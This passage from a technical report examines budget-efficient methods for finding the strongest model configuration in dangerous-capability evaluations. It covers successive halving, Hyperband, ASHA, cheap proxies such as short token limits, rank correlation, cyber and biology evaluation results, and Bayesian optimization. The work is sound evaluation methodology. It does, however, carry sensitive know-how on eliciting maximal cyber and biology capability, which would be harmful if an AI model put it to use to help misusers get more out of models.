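Because the weak assumptions leave the envelopes unknown, no amount of testing can prove that a configuration is the best, or rule one out. A fine-tuned model that has scored zero for 1,000 steps could start succeeding at step 1,001. The paper does give a fallback guarantee, which it describes as showing that successive halving can't do much worse than equal sharing. That description is accurate for large budgets but not for the worked case, where the guarantee limits simple regret to 12 times the envelope's width after 6 runs, compared with twice its width after 36 runs for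 equal sharing.

In practice, successive halving did well on conventional machine-learning models. One experiment tuned a film-rating predictor by choosing among 64 candidate settings, the same as the number of configurations in the worked case. Equal sharing took two to eight times as long as successive halving to reach the same error. Successive Rejects did about as well as successive halving in that experiment.

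### Hyperband

Successive halving requires the user to choose how many configurations to start with. On a fixed budget, starting with more makes it likelier that a good one is included but leaves fewer runs for each before the first cut. The best number depends on how quickly early scores settle near their final values and on how common good configurations are, and evaluators rarely know either.

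*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) hedges by running successive halving several times, with different balances between the number of configurations and the resource each one starts with. Its two inputs are R, the most resource that any one configuration can receive, and the reduction factor η. Each cut keeps one configuration in η. Each run, called a bracket, starts its configurations on R/ηˢ units each, where s is the number of cuts, and multiplies that amount by η after every cut.

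For R = 81 and η = 3, the paper's table gives these numbers of configurations at each level:

| Bracket | 1 unit | 3 units | 9 units | 27 units | 81 units |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| s = 4 | 81 | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| s = 3 | | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| s = 2 | | | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| s = 1 | | | | 6 | 2 |
| s = 0 | | | | | 5 |

The first bracket tries 81 configurations very briefly. The last makes no early cuts at all and gives five random configurations the full 81 units. At the end, Hyperband returns the best configuration from any bracket. (The formula in the paper's pseudocode gives 34, 15 and 8 starting configurations for the middle three brackets, where the table has 27, 9 and 6.)

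Hyperband is guaranteed to need only logarithmically more budget than successive halving would, even when the envelopes and the distribution of final scores are unknown. This guarantee assumes that the configurations are drawn at random from a fixed pool and that their scores converge. With five brackets, Hyperband still does about five times the work of a single bracket.

Li and colleagues tested Hyperband on image classifiers and other conventional models. On three image datasets, it was more than 20 times faster than random search. In most of their experiments, however, the most aggressive bracket on its own beat the full Hyperband, so hedging across brackets was unnecessary. Early results were usually a good guide to a model's quality. They are a poor guide on a dangerous-capability test where nearly every early run fails, so the cautious brackets are worth more there.

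Hyperband did poorly on 117 mostly small datasets, where random search with twice the budget beat every other method. Many of the models took only seconds to train, so the overhead of starting each one used up most of the savings. Evaluators also face start-up costs. If getting a new configuration to work takes an hour of expert time, it costs as much as 30 runs. Starting 81 configurations would then cost as much as 2,430 runs, which is more than the worked case's whole budget.

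Hyperband also doesn't suit a short list. Suppose the evaluator in the worked case sets a minimum of 22 tasks per configuration, a maximum of 198 and η = 3. By the pseudocode's formula, the three brackets start with nine, five and three configurations and use 1,518 runs in total. That uses two-thirds of the budget on 17 of the 64 configurations and leaves a 73 percent chance that the best one is never run. Successive halving on the whole list tries every configuration. Hyperband makes more sense for the full space of 10,240 configurations, which no budget could cover.

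### Cutting without waiting for the slowest run

Successive halving can't drop any configurations until every run in the round has finished. If one agent takes six hours on a task that the others finish in one, most of the machines sit idle. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the usual remedy, the asynchronous successive halving algorithm (ASHA), which lets each group of configurations grow as results come in.

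*A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) introduces ASHA. Configurations that have received the same amount of resource form a rung. When a machine becomes free, ASHA checks the rungs from the top down for a configuration that ranks in the best 1/η of its rung and hasn't yet moved up. If it finds one, the machine tests that configuration at the next rung. Otherwise, the machine starts a new configuration on the bottom rung.

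With nine configurations, a maximum of nine units per configuration and η = 3, running a separate copy of successive halving on each machine takes three times as long as one full test to produce the first fully tested configuration. ASHA on nine machines produces its first in 13/9 the time of one full test, or in the same time as one full test if each configuration can resume from where it stopped.

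ASHA sometimes promotes a configuration that looks good among the few that have finished but turns out to be mediocre once the rest finish. Li and colleagues estimate about √n such mistakes on a bottom rung of n configurations, or eight for the 64 in the worked case. At 12 further runs each, those mistakes would waste 96 runs, or $480. ASHA doesn't drop any configuration permanently while a rung is still growing, so one that was left behind can move up later.

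On one image-classification problem, ASHA took about 700 minutes to reach a certain error rate on a single machine, and under 25 minutes to reach it on 25 machines. With 25 machines, it also clearly beat ordinary successive halving, because training times varied a lot between configurations. With 500 machines and an older type of language model, ASHA found a good configuration about three times as fast as Vizier, Google's internal tuning service.

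ASHA doesn't need a fixed list of configurations at the start, so an expert can add one at any time. But the default settings need changing for an evaluation, because they start each configuration on 1/256 of the maximum resource, which is less than one task if the maximum is 200 tasks. Slow configurations are also at some disadvantage. A scaffold that calls the model many times per step reaches each rung late, and faster ones may have used much of the budget by then.

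### What the resource is

In an evaluation, the resource that grows between cuts could be tasks, attempts at each task, tokens per run or fine-tuning steps. The choice affects how to interpret an early score and whether the evaluator can build on earlier work after a cut. In the worked case, restarting every survivor from scratch in each round would increase the work needed to reach the totals in the first table from 2,304 runs ($11,520) to 3,852 runs ($19,260).

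Tasks are the simplest choice, because a score on six tasks stays valid when the evaluator adds 12 more. In *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection*, Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues (2024) chose prompts this way on ten ordinary, harmless benchmarks, combining Hyperband with a surrogate model. Each stage kept the earlier questions and added new ones, and only prompts tested on the full set could win. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly run only the missing tasks when choosing between scaffolds.

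If the tasks come in random order, the early scores are noisy but not biased, and ordinary statistics apply. In a fixed order, the first six tasks might all concern cyberattacks, and the first cut would then drop configurations that are good only at biology. It is safer to draw each round's tasks from every hazard and difficulty level, and to give all the surviving configurations the same tasks.

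Attempts are also easy to extend, since the evaluator can keep the old ones and add more. The share of tasks solved at least once can only rise with more attempts, so it always converges, as the non-stochastic analysis requires. But the ranking of configurations may reverse as attempts are added. Suppose configuration X solves the same 30 percent of tasks every time and no others, while Y has a 10 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt. After one attempt per task, X leads by about 30 percent to 10. After ten, Y has solved about 65 percent and X still 30 percent. If the evaluator is concerned about someone who can try ten times, cutting after the first attempt would drop Y, the better configuration.

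Tokens are harder to use as the resource because an agent that stopped at 100,000 tokens can continue only if the evaluator saved its conversation, its files, any running programs and, in a cyber test, the state of the target system. Even then, the result may differ from that of a run that had the higher limit from the start, because some scaffolds adjust their plans to the tokens available. In the Hyperband paper, Li and colleagues describe a similar problem: when the best value of a setting depends on the amount of resource, early results are a poor guide to later ones. For example, a scaffold that writes a full plan before using any tool may use most of a small token limit on planning and score nothing, but it could be the best configuration with a large limit. Dropping configurations based on their results at a low token limit is therefore risky unless there is evidence that early and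 final rankings agree.

Fine-tuning steps are closest to what Jamieson and Talwalkar considered. To resume training, the evaluator has to save the model's weights, the states of the optimiser and random-number generators, and the position in the training data. Even then, if the learning rate was scheduled to fall to zero at step 1,000, continuing to step 10,000 is not the same as planning for 10,000 steps from the start.

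With fine-tuning, measuring the scores can also cost more than the training. Successive halving needs about 2n measurements, while Successive Rejects needs about n²/2. For 64 recipes, that is roughly 129 measurements against 2,080. If each measurement takes 20 runs at $5 per run, halving costs about $12,900 and Successive Rejects about $208,000. This difference is the strongest practical reason to prefer halving for fine-tuned models.

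Time or money can also serve as the resource. Coullon and colleagues gave each candidate the same number of seconds, so that fast but rough settings competed fairly with slow and accurate ones. An evaluator could give each configuration the same number of dollars, which would let a cheap scaffold make more attempts than an expensive one. Equal dollar budgets reflect the situation of a misuser with limited money better than equal numbers of runs do.

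Whatever the resource, the evaluator may find out too late that the maximum was too low, for instance if the finalists were still improving at the highest token limit. *Iterative Deepening Hyperband* (Brandt, Wever and colleagues, 2023) presents three ways to raise the maximum without discarding the earlier search. All of them add new configurations to fill the larger brackets. The first, which takes the least computation, keeps every earlier promotion, even if a new configuration has since done better. The second, the strictest, ranks old and new configurations together at each level and may drop ones it had already promoted. The third also ranks them together, but readmits a dropped configuration if its earlier results at a higher level were good enough. On standard machine-learning benchmarks, all three saved a lot of computation with little loss in quality. The third looks the safest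 for a dangerous-capability search, because it gives another chance to a configuration that was dropped early by bad luck.

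## Whether cheap runs predict full results

Successive halving is safe only if early rankings agree with final ones. The same condition applies to every cheap substitute for a full evaluation. An evaluator can cut costs in at least six ways:

| What the evaluator cuts | Cheap version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 tasks | All 200 tasks |
| Tokens or time | Stop each run at 2.5 million tokens | Stop at 50 million |
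| The model | A smaller model | The model under test |
| Difficulty | Tell the agent which flaw to attack | Let it find the flaw |
| Physical work | Written questions about laboratory methods | People doing the work in a laboratory |
| Expert marking | A language model marks the answers | A biologist marks them |

Fidelity is how closely a reduced evaluation approximates the full one, and more runs can't compensate for low fidelity. If a configuration needs 30 million tokens to succeed, a thousand runs that stop at 2.5 million will all fail.

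### Order matters more than scores

A search uses scores from partial runs only to decide which configurations to keep. A test that halves every score works perfectly for this because it preserves the ranking, though it can't be used to report what the model can do. A test that gets every score right to within 3 points can still put the wrong configuration first when the leaders are 5 points apart, because errors in opposite directions can add up to 6 points.

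Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. Kendall's τ looks at every pair of configurations. If the two tests agree on the order of C pairs and disagree on D, and there are no ties, then for n configurations

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The share of pairs in the right order is (τ + 1)/2, so a τ of 0.8 means 90 percent. Spearman's ρ uses dᵢ, the number of places by which configuration i moves between the two rankings:

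ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ can both be close to 1 even when the search has failed. Suppose a preliminary test ranks 64 configurations perfectly except that it puts the best one 17th. Only 16 of the 2,016 pairs are in the wrong order, so τ is 0.98 and ρ is 0.99, but a search that keeps the top 16 for full testing drops the best configuration. It therefore helps to have measures that focus on the top of the ranking. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025), a paper on shrinking benchmarks, reports how many of the top 50 models a small set of questions recovers and what share of models stay within a few places of their true rank.

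### Crossing curves

The order can also change because some configurations start slowly. Suppose configuration X attacks a target straight away, while Y first maps the whole system:

| Token limit | X | Y |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 20% | 8% |
| 4 million | 24% | 18% |
| 16 million | 28% | 28% |
| 64 million | 32% | 38% |

A search that eliminates the lower-scoring configuration at 4 million tokens drops Y, which scores 6 points higher than the other at 64 million. Y's score rises faster between 1 and 4 million tokens, which suggests that it could overtake the other, and extending both trend lines to 64 million would predict the final scores correctly here. But extending the lines also magnifies the noise in them. With 36 independent runs of each configuration, the projected 6-point lead has a standard error of about 19 points.

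Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, found crossings like this in real models. They trained three small open models on competition mathematics by reinforcement learning, and cut off every training answer at a fixed length. They then tested the trained and original models on harmless mathematics problems at several token limits. For one model, trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the results were:

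| Token limit | Original model | After training |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

In all 18 main training runs, the trained model scored higher than the original at small token budgets but lower at large ones. An evaluator who compared fine-tuning recipes at 8,000 tokens would choose the trained model, even though it scored 22 points lower than the original at 64,000. The gap was much smaller on other subjects, with a model trained the same way ending up 2.2 points behind the original on graduate science questions and 1.0 behind on coding.

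The original model did badly at 8,000 tokens largely because it was still reasoning when it reached the limit, which happened on 95 percent of the mathematics answers. Zavidnyi and colleagues tried stopping its reasoning at the limit and asking for an answer, which raised its score at 4,000 tokens by 8.9 points in mathematics and 56.2 points in science. Evaluators who use short runs to compare configurations on question-and-answer tasks could do the same. It would help less in a cyberattack test, where an agent that has not yet broken in has no answer to give.

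### What more tokens buy

The strongest evidence on token limits for agents comes from cyber tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes experiments AISI ran with the security company Irregular, in which agents could use up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns. Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8 percent of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the larger limits.

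AISI's runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, twice the price in the worked case. At that price, the budget of $11,520 covers 1,152 runs, or 18 for each of the 64 configurations. Shorter runs would allow more per configuration, but the hardest tests give no successes at low limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that no model completed a simulated network attack called The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A search that stopped runs at 10 million tokens and counted only completed attacks would have to choose among its configurations at random.

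Counting partial progress gives the search useful data from runs that don't finish the task. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) plots the average number completed against tokens used, up to 100 million. Even that limit may be too low for a full test, because AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

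A model's measured ability can depend heavily on the token limit. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For one recent model, this estimate rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

These results show that short runs give the wrong scores, but it's less clear how often they also rank models incorrectly. If the stronger model also improves faster as runs get longer, its lead grows and the ranking stays the same. AISI compared different models, but an evaluator needs to know whether different scaffolds and prompts for the same model keep their order. AISI lists predicting high-budget results from lower-budget runs as an open question and is developing methods for it.

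Results outside cyber are mixed. On HealthBench, which tests health advice, every model in AISI's study stopped improving within its usual token limit. AISI's explanation is that more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on general agent tasks and also found that longer runs stopped helping after a point. In *Proof of Time* (2026), where agents judged scientific ideas, raising the limit from 15 messages to 50 helped Claude models most, while GPT models levelled off earlier. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), one agent's success rate on web tasks fell from 83.3 to 80.6 percent when it considered eight times as many combinations of plans and actions.

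How an evaluator divides tokens among sessions also matters. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on 14 harmless optimization problems for up to 100 million tokens per session. They compared the agents' progress with starting afresh several times and keeping the best result. The agents often improved faster than this baseline at first, but all of them were slower by the end. On one packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens did better than either one long session or ten short ones. Larger budgets favour more sessions, so a search with a small token budget may choose too few for a larger one.

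Liu and colleagues also compared agents with past human contestants in a programming contest. The agents plateaued within a day, while the top ten humans kept improving for days and overtook them, so a short test would have ranked the agents first.

### Fewer tasks

Cutting the number of tasks is less risky than cutting tokens if the remaining tasks are a random sample. Researchers have tried to do better than random sampling by picking especially informative tasks. The best-known early method is tinyBenchmarks (2024). According to *Scales++* (2025), tinyBenchmarks estimated full benchmark scores to within 2 percent on average, using an item-response model fitted to results from 319 earlier models.

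A small average error doesn't guarantee the right order among close competitors. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, analyzed published results from hundreds of models on ordinary knowledge and reasoning tests. They used some models' results to choose small sets of questions, then checked whether those questions put pairs of other models in the right order at least 80 percent of the time.

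No method met that standard with ten questions for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Telling similar models apart often took as many as 250 questions, and with that many, random sampling did about as well as the specialised methods. When all the models were of similar size, 25 questions were too few for 51 percent of the comparisons.

More recent work has improved the predictions but has not settled whether specialized methods for selecting questions are worth the effort. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, chose questions that overlap little and fitted a fairly simple regression to them. This gave smaller errors and better rankings than earlier methods, but the advantage disappeared when they had very little past data. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) tested two selection rules based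 on item-response models, and neither reliably beat random selection at recovering the full ranking. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers and concluded that no single proportion of tasks is safe to remove from every benchmark.

An evaluator with a new set of prompts and scaffolds usually has very little past data. Random sampling is then a sensible default.

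Agent evaluations have fewer tasks, and changing the scaffold can make predictions based on past results less accurate. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) covers eight benchmarks of harmless tasks, such as coding and web browsing, with 33 scaffolds. Small sets of tasks predicted rankings much more reliably than scores. With the best selection method for each benchmark, Spearman's ρ stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in every kind of test, while the share of variation in scores that the predictions explained fell from 90 percent to as little as 54 percent. Even for scaffolds absent from the earlier data, about 90 percent of pairs were in the right order.

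Ndzomga recommends keeping only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents solved, because a task with pass rate p provides information in proportion to p(1 − p), which is highest when half the agents pass. This rule removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks from seven of the benchmarks, and its average ρ was 0.94. Choosing the hardest tasks gave a ρ of 0.64, because a task that every agent fails doesn't help distinguish between them.

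That advice is risky for dangerous-capability tests, where the hardest tasks may be the reason for the evaluation. In the earlier example with three configurations, only C ever solved the hardest cyber task. A filter that removes tasks with low pass rates would remove that task and the evidence in C's favour. A benchmark may also have too few tasks of middling difficulty. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, only four of 65 tasks fell within Ndzomga's range, and the rule did poorly. Ndzomga also advises against using the rule for claims about absolute capability.

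Evaluators could skip a benchmark if they could predict its results from those of others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) made such predictions from public scores, with a typical error of 4.6 points. The predictions kept 92.1 percent of pairs in the correct order, allowing a margin of 5 points. In the worked case, the best configuration leads the next three by 5 points, so predictions this accurate could rule out weak configurations but couldn't identify the best one.

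### Smaller models and easier tasks

Little direct evidence exists on using a small model to choose a configuration for a larger one. Starace's GAIA results are a reason for caution, because an evaluator who screened scaffolds with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably have dropped the plan-first scaffold that suited Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But these models come from different developers, and scaffold rankings may agree more often between two sizes of the same model. Substituting an earlier generation of a model raises similar problems.

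Easier tasks can help when the full ones produce almost no successes. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested four models on 1,148 simulated networks and varied how much information the models had about their targets. All four succeeded substantially more often when told which services to attack and which published flaws those services had, and clear differences between the models remained. However, these hints remove the work of finding the flaw. A scaffold whose main advantage is better scanning would lose that advantage on the easier tasks, and the search might drop the scaffold as a result.

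A task can also become too easy to distinguish the best models. In AISI's May results, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in the narrower cyber suite on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. On The Last Ones, a harder test, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Ten attempts each are too few to confirm that Mythos Preview is better, because two equally capable models would produce a split at least that favourable to Mythos Preview nearly one time in five.

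### Written tests and physical work

Written biology tests are much cheaper than laboratory experiments, and leading models already outperform experts on several of them. Only a laboratory trial can show whether using these models lets untrained people do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. The participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus they produced was a common gene-therapy tool carrying a fluorescent marker.

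Hong and colleagues chose the models for their scores on written tests of protocols, virology and DNA cloning, and switched off the safety filters. The main measure was whether participants completed three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

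The trial doesn't rule out a benefit. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the group without them. Combining the results across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

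They give several reasons why scores on written tests might overstate how much a model helps a novice. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. In this trial, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Some of the skill is also in handling equipment and judging how cells look. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and two in five participants with language models never uploaded an image for help.

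The trial compared people who had the models with people who didn't, so it can't show whether the configuration that scores best on written tests would also help people most in the laboratory. Finding out would take a separate group for each configuration. With about 75 people per group, as in this trial, testing all 64 configurations would require about 4,800 participants. An evaluator therefore has to search with written tests and keep physical trials for one or two finalists. The models in the trial also date from June to August 2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst case for newer systems.

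Partial progress may be a useful middle level of fidelity. People with language models were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, even though slightly fewer of them completed all three core tasks. Intermediate steps give many more data points than completions do, but a configuration that helps people start may not help them finish.

### Automatic graders

An automatic grader saves expert time but can favour some configurations over others. It might, for example, be too generous to long, confident answers. Ling and colleagues warn that a grader's overall accuracy can hide errors on particular kinds of item. They describe a common remedy, which is to let the grader mark everything and have experts check a random sample. The corrected score is

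grader's average on all answers + average of (expert mark − grader mark) on the checked answers.

Suppose the grader passes 40 percent of configuration A's answers and 36 percent of B's. An expert checks 50 answers from each and changes five of A's passes to fails, but only one of B's. The corrected scores are 30 percent for A and 34 percent for B, so the order reverses. But with so few checks the standard error is about 5 points, and the evaluator would need more to be confident that B is better. If each check takes ten minutes, these 100 already cost $2,500 at the worked case's rate of $150 an hour, more than a fifth of the budget.

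### Testing a proxy before relying on it

Multi-fidelity optimization combines cheap and full results in one search. A simple version assumes that

full score = b × cheap score + discrepancy.

The search estimates b and the discrepancy from configurations that have had both a cheap run and a full one. It can rely mostly on cheap runs if the discrepancy is small. If the discrepancy is large and varies between configurations, cheap runs provide little information about full results, and the money spent on them is wasted.

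*Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources* (Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues, 2022) points out that a poor cheap source can make a multi-fidelity search more expensive than one that uses only full tests. The paper's method, rMFBO, adds a safeguard to existing multi-fidelity methods. The paper proves that, with high probability, a search with the safeguard falls behind a full-test search by at most a set bound. On numerical test problems, rMFBO did better than earlier multi-fidelity methods when the cheap sources were unreliable. Even with this guarantee, the evaluator still benefits from spotting a bad source early.

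A small pilot can test whether cheap runs predict full results. In the worked case, the evaluator could run eight configurations on the same 36 tasks at the full token limit, which would take 288 runs and cost $1,440. The configurations should include different scaffolds and some that do badly in short runs, because a pilot of only early leaders would miss any configuration that starts slowly but does well at the full limit. If the proxy is a lower token limit, the evaluator can get the cheap results from the same runs, since the logs show which had succeeded by 2.5 million tokens. Scaffolds that change their plans to fit the limit need separate short runs.

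Pilot results can also help set a margin for dropping configurations. Let m be the largest change in the score difference between any two configurations from the cheap test to the full one. The search can safely drop any configuration that trails the leader by more than m points on the cheap test, because it can't catch up on the full one. In the crossing example, X leads Y by 6 points at 4 million tokens and trails by 6 at 64 million, so m is 12 and a search using that margin would have kept Y.

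Eight configurations give only a rough estimate of m. If two configurations each succeed around 30 percent of the time, the measured difference between them after 36 runs each has a standard error of up to about 11 percentage points. Running both on the same tasks reduces this error. The pilot may also miss all the exceptions. If six of the 64 configurations are slow starters, a random sample of eight contains none of them 43 percent of the time.

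Checking the cheap test against full results is therefore worth continuing during the search. For leaderboards, Ndzomga suggests occasional full runs and reselecting the tasks if ρ falls below 0.75. That threshold is too lenient for finding the best configuration, which a search can miss even when ρ is 0.99. A better check is to run the full test on a few randomly chosen configurations that the cheap test ranked low. If any of them matches the leaders, the evaluator should widen the margin for keeping configurations and bring back others that were narrowly eliminated.

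Suppose the pilot goes well and a short run costs 50 cents. Screening all 64 configurations with 36 short runs each costs $1,152. Setting aside another $1,150 for full tests of low-ranked configurations leaves $7,778, enough for about 97 full runs on each of 16 survivors. If the pilot shows that short runs are a bad proxy, the evaluator can go back to equal sharing, because the eight pilot configurations have already had their 36 full runs and the remaining 2,016 runs are exactly enough to give 36 to each of the other 56.

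## Bayesian optimization: choosing the next run from a model of past ones

Bayesian optimization uses the results of past runs to choose which configuration to test next, whereas Hyperband draws configurations at random. For example, if every configuration with a debugger has done well so far, an untested one with a debugger is more likely to do well than one without. Engineers have designed systems with Bayesian optimization since the 1960s, and it became popular for tuning machine-learning models in the 2010s.

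The method needs a surrogate model, which predicts the score of every configuration from past results and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It also needs an acquisition function, a rule that turns those predictions into a choice. The search then goes in a loop:

1. Test a few configurations chosen at random.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the scores so far.
3. Compute the acquisition function for every candidate and test the one with the highest value.
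4. Add the new score and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The evaluator finally recommends the configuration with the highest predicted score, or the best of those tested.

### Gaussian processes and kernels

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown scores of all the configurations as a single draw from a joint normal distribution. Before any testing, every configuration has the same expected score m. The kernel k(x, x′) is the assumed covariance between the scores of configurations x and x′. If it is large, a good result for x raises the prediction for x′.

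Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, gives this common kernel:

k(x, x′) = c × exp(−Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²).

Here c is the variance of a score before testing, and wᵢ is a weight for how much component i matters. For a tool that is on or off, the squared difference is 0 or 1. For a choice of scaffold, it can be 0 if the scaffolds are the same and 1 if they differ. The search estimates the weights from the scores, usually by taking the values that make those scores most probable. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, recommend averaging over many plausible weights instead, so that the search doesn't rely on a single estimate from a handful of tests.

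Let X be the configurations tested so far, y their scores, K the matrix of covariances among them and ν the variance of the noise in a score. The prediction for any configuration x then has mean and variance

μ(x) = m + k(x, X) (K + νI)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) (K + νI)⁻¹ k(X, x),

where I is the identity matrix. With a single tested configuration a, these reduce to

μ(x) = m + (y − m) × k(x, a) / (k(a, a) + ν)

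σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, a)² / (k(a, a) + ν).

Suppose the evaluator expects a typical configuration to succeed 20 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so m is 0.20 and c is 0.01. Configuration A succeeds in 16 of 40 runs, a score of 0.40 with noise variance 0.4 × 0.6 / 40 = 0.006. Configuration B differs from A by one tool, and the kernel gives their scores a correlation of 0.8. Configuration C has a different scaffold and a correlation with A of 0.1. For B the mean is

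0.20 + 0.20 × 0.008 / 0.016 = 0.30,

with a standard deviation of 0.077. The prediction for C hardly moves, at 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A's own prediction is 0.325, well below its measured 0.40, because a score so far above the average probably owes something to luck.

### Expected improvement

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. Write f* for the best score so far. A test of x improves on it by μ − f* if the prediction is exactly right, but the true score could be higher or lower, and a lower one costs nothing because the evaluator keeps the old best. Averaging the improvement over all possible scores, and counting it as zero whenever x falls short, gives

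EI(x) = (μ − f*) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/σ,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ its density.

Take a best score of 0.40 and two candidates. One has a predicted score of 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so z = −0.2 and

EI = −0.02 × 0.421 + 0.10 × 0.391 = 0.031.

The other has a predicted score of 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so z = 0.5 and

EI = 0.01 × 0.691 + 0.02 × 0.352 = 0.014.

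The search tests the less certain one, even though its predicted score is below the current best. It has only a 42 percent chance of beating 0.40, compared with 69 percent for its rival, but it could win by a lot. (The closed form printed in Frazier's tutorial is wrong when the prediction exceeds the best score, and would give 0.010 for the second candidate. The version above follows Snoek and colleagues.)

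Now return to A, B and C. With A's predicted 0.325 as the score to beat, the expected improvement is 0.020 for B and 0.006 for C, so the search tests B. Suppose B succeeds in only 8 of 40 runs. Refitting the surrogate, with the same noise variance for both tests, gives:

| Configuration | Prediction after testing A | Prediction after testing A and B |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.325 ± 0.061 | 0.300 ± 0.055 |
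| B | 0.300 ± 0.077 | 0.250 ± 0.055 |
| C | 0.213 ± 0.100 | 0.210 ± 0.100 |

B's poor result also lowers the estimate for A, because the kernel assumes that the two have similar scores. C's expected improvement rises to 0.010, because the score to beat is now lower.

### Noisy scores

Expected improvement assumes that a test reveals the true score, so a configuration never needs testing twice. Noisy scores violate this assumption. In the example, applying the formula to A gives 0.022, more than twice C's value, which suggests running A again. But another 40 runs of A would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of changing which configuration the evaluator recommends, compared with 12 percent for 40 runs of C.

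The knowledge gradient, another acquisition function in Frazier's tutorial, measures this directly. It is the amount by which a test should raise the highest predicted score anywhere on the list:

KG(x) = expected value of (highest μ after testing x) − (highest μ now).

It is about 0.0045 for C and practically zero for A. Frazier reports that the knowledge gradient can do much better than expected improvement when noise is substantial. The knowledge gradient also fits the evaluator's aim of making a good final recommendation.

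Standard Gaussian processes assume the noise is normal and has the same variance everywhere. Pass-or-fail scores violate this, since the variance of a single run is 0.25 at a 50 percent success rate but about 0.01 at 1 percent. *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* (2021) warns that this kind of noise is hard to handle even with few settings. Averaging over 40 runs helps when success rates are moderate but does little at 1 percent, where most configurations would score exactly zero.

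### Improvement per dollar

Configurations also differ in how much time and money they take to test. Snoek and colleagues divide expected improvement by the predicted duration of the test, and point out that the same rule works with monetary cost in place of duration. Because the duration of a new test isn't known in advance, they predict it with a second Gaussian process fitted to the logarithm of past durations.

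Suppose the uncertain candidate above uses a scaffold that costs $15 a run and its rival costs $5. Forty runs cost $600 and $200. The expected improvement per $100 is 0.5 percentage points for the uncertain candidate and 0.7 for its rival, so the rival now ranks higher.

This rule can keep a search on cheap configurations for too long. A misuser with plenty of money cares about the best result, and in cyber tests the best results have needed very long runs. An evaluator could divide by cost early on and ignore it for the last few tests, when the goal is to find the strongest configuration.

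When several tests run at once, Snoek and colleagues choose the next one by averaging the acquisition function over the possible results of those still running. Frazier describes a faster approximation that assumes each unfinished test will come out as predicted.

### Random forests and the tree-structured Parzen estimator

Gaussian processes suit numerical settings such as temperature, but they need special kernels when a setting exists only if another is switched on, such as the number of pages a browser may open. Two older alternatives handle these conditional settings more easily.

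SMAC uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each split the past tests by features such as whether a debugger is available and whether the scaffold is ReAct. It averages the trees' predictions and uses the disagreement between them as its measure of uncertainty. A tree can represent a tool that helps only within one scaffold, because it can split on the scaffold first and then on the tool.

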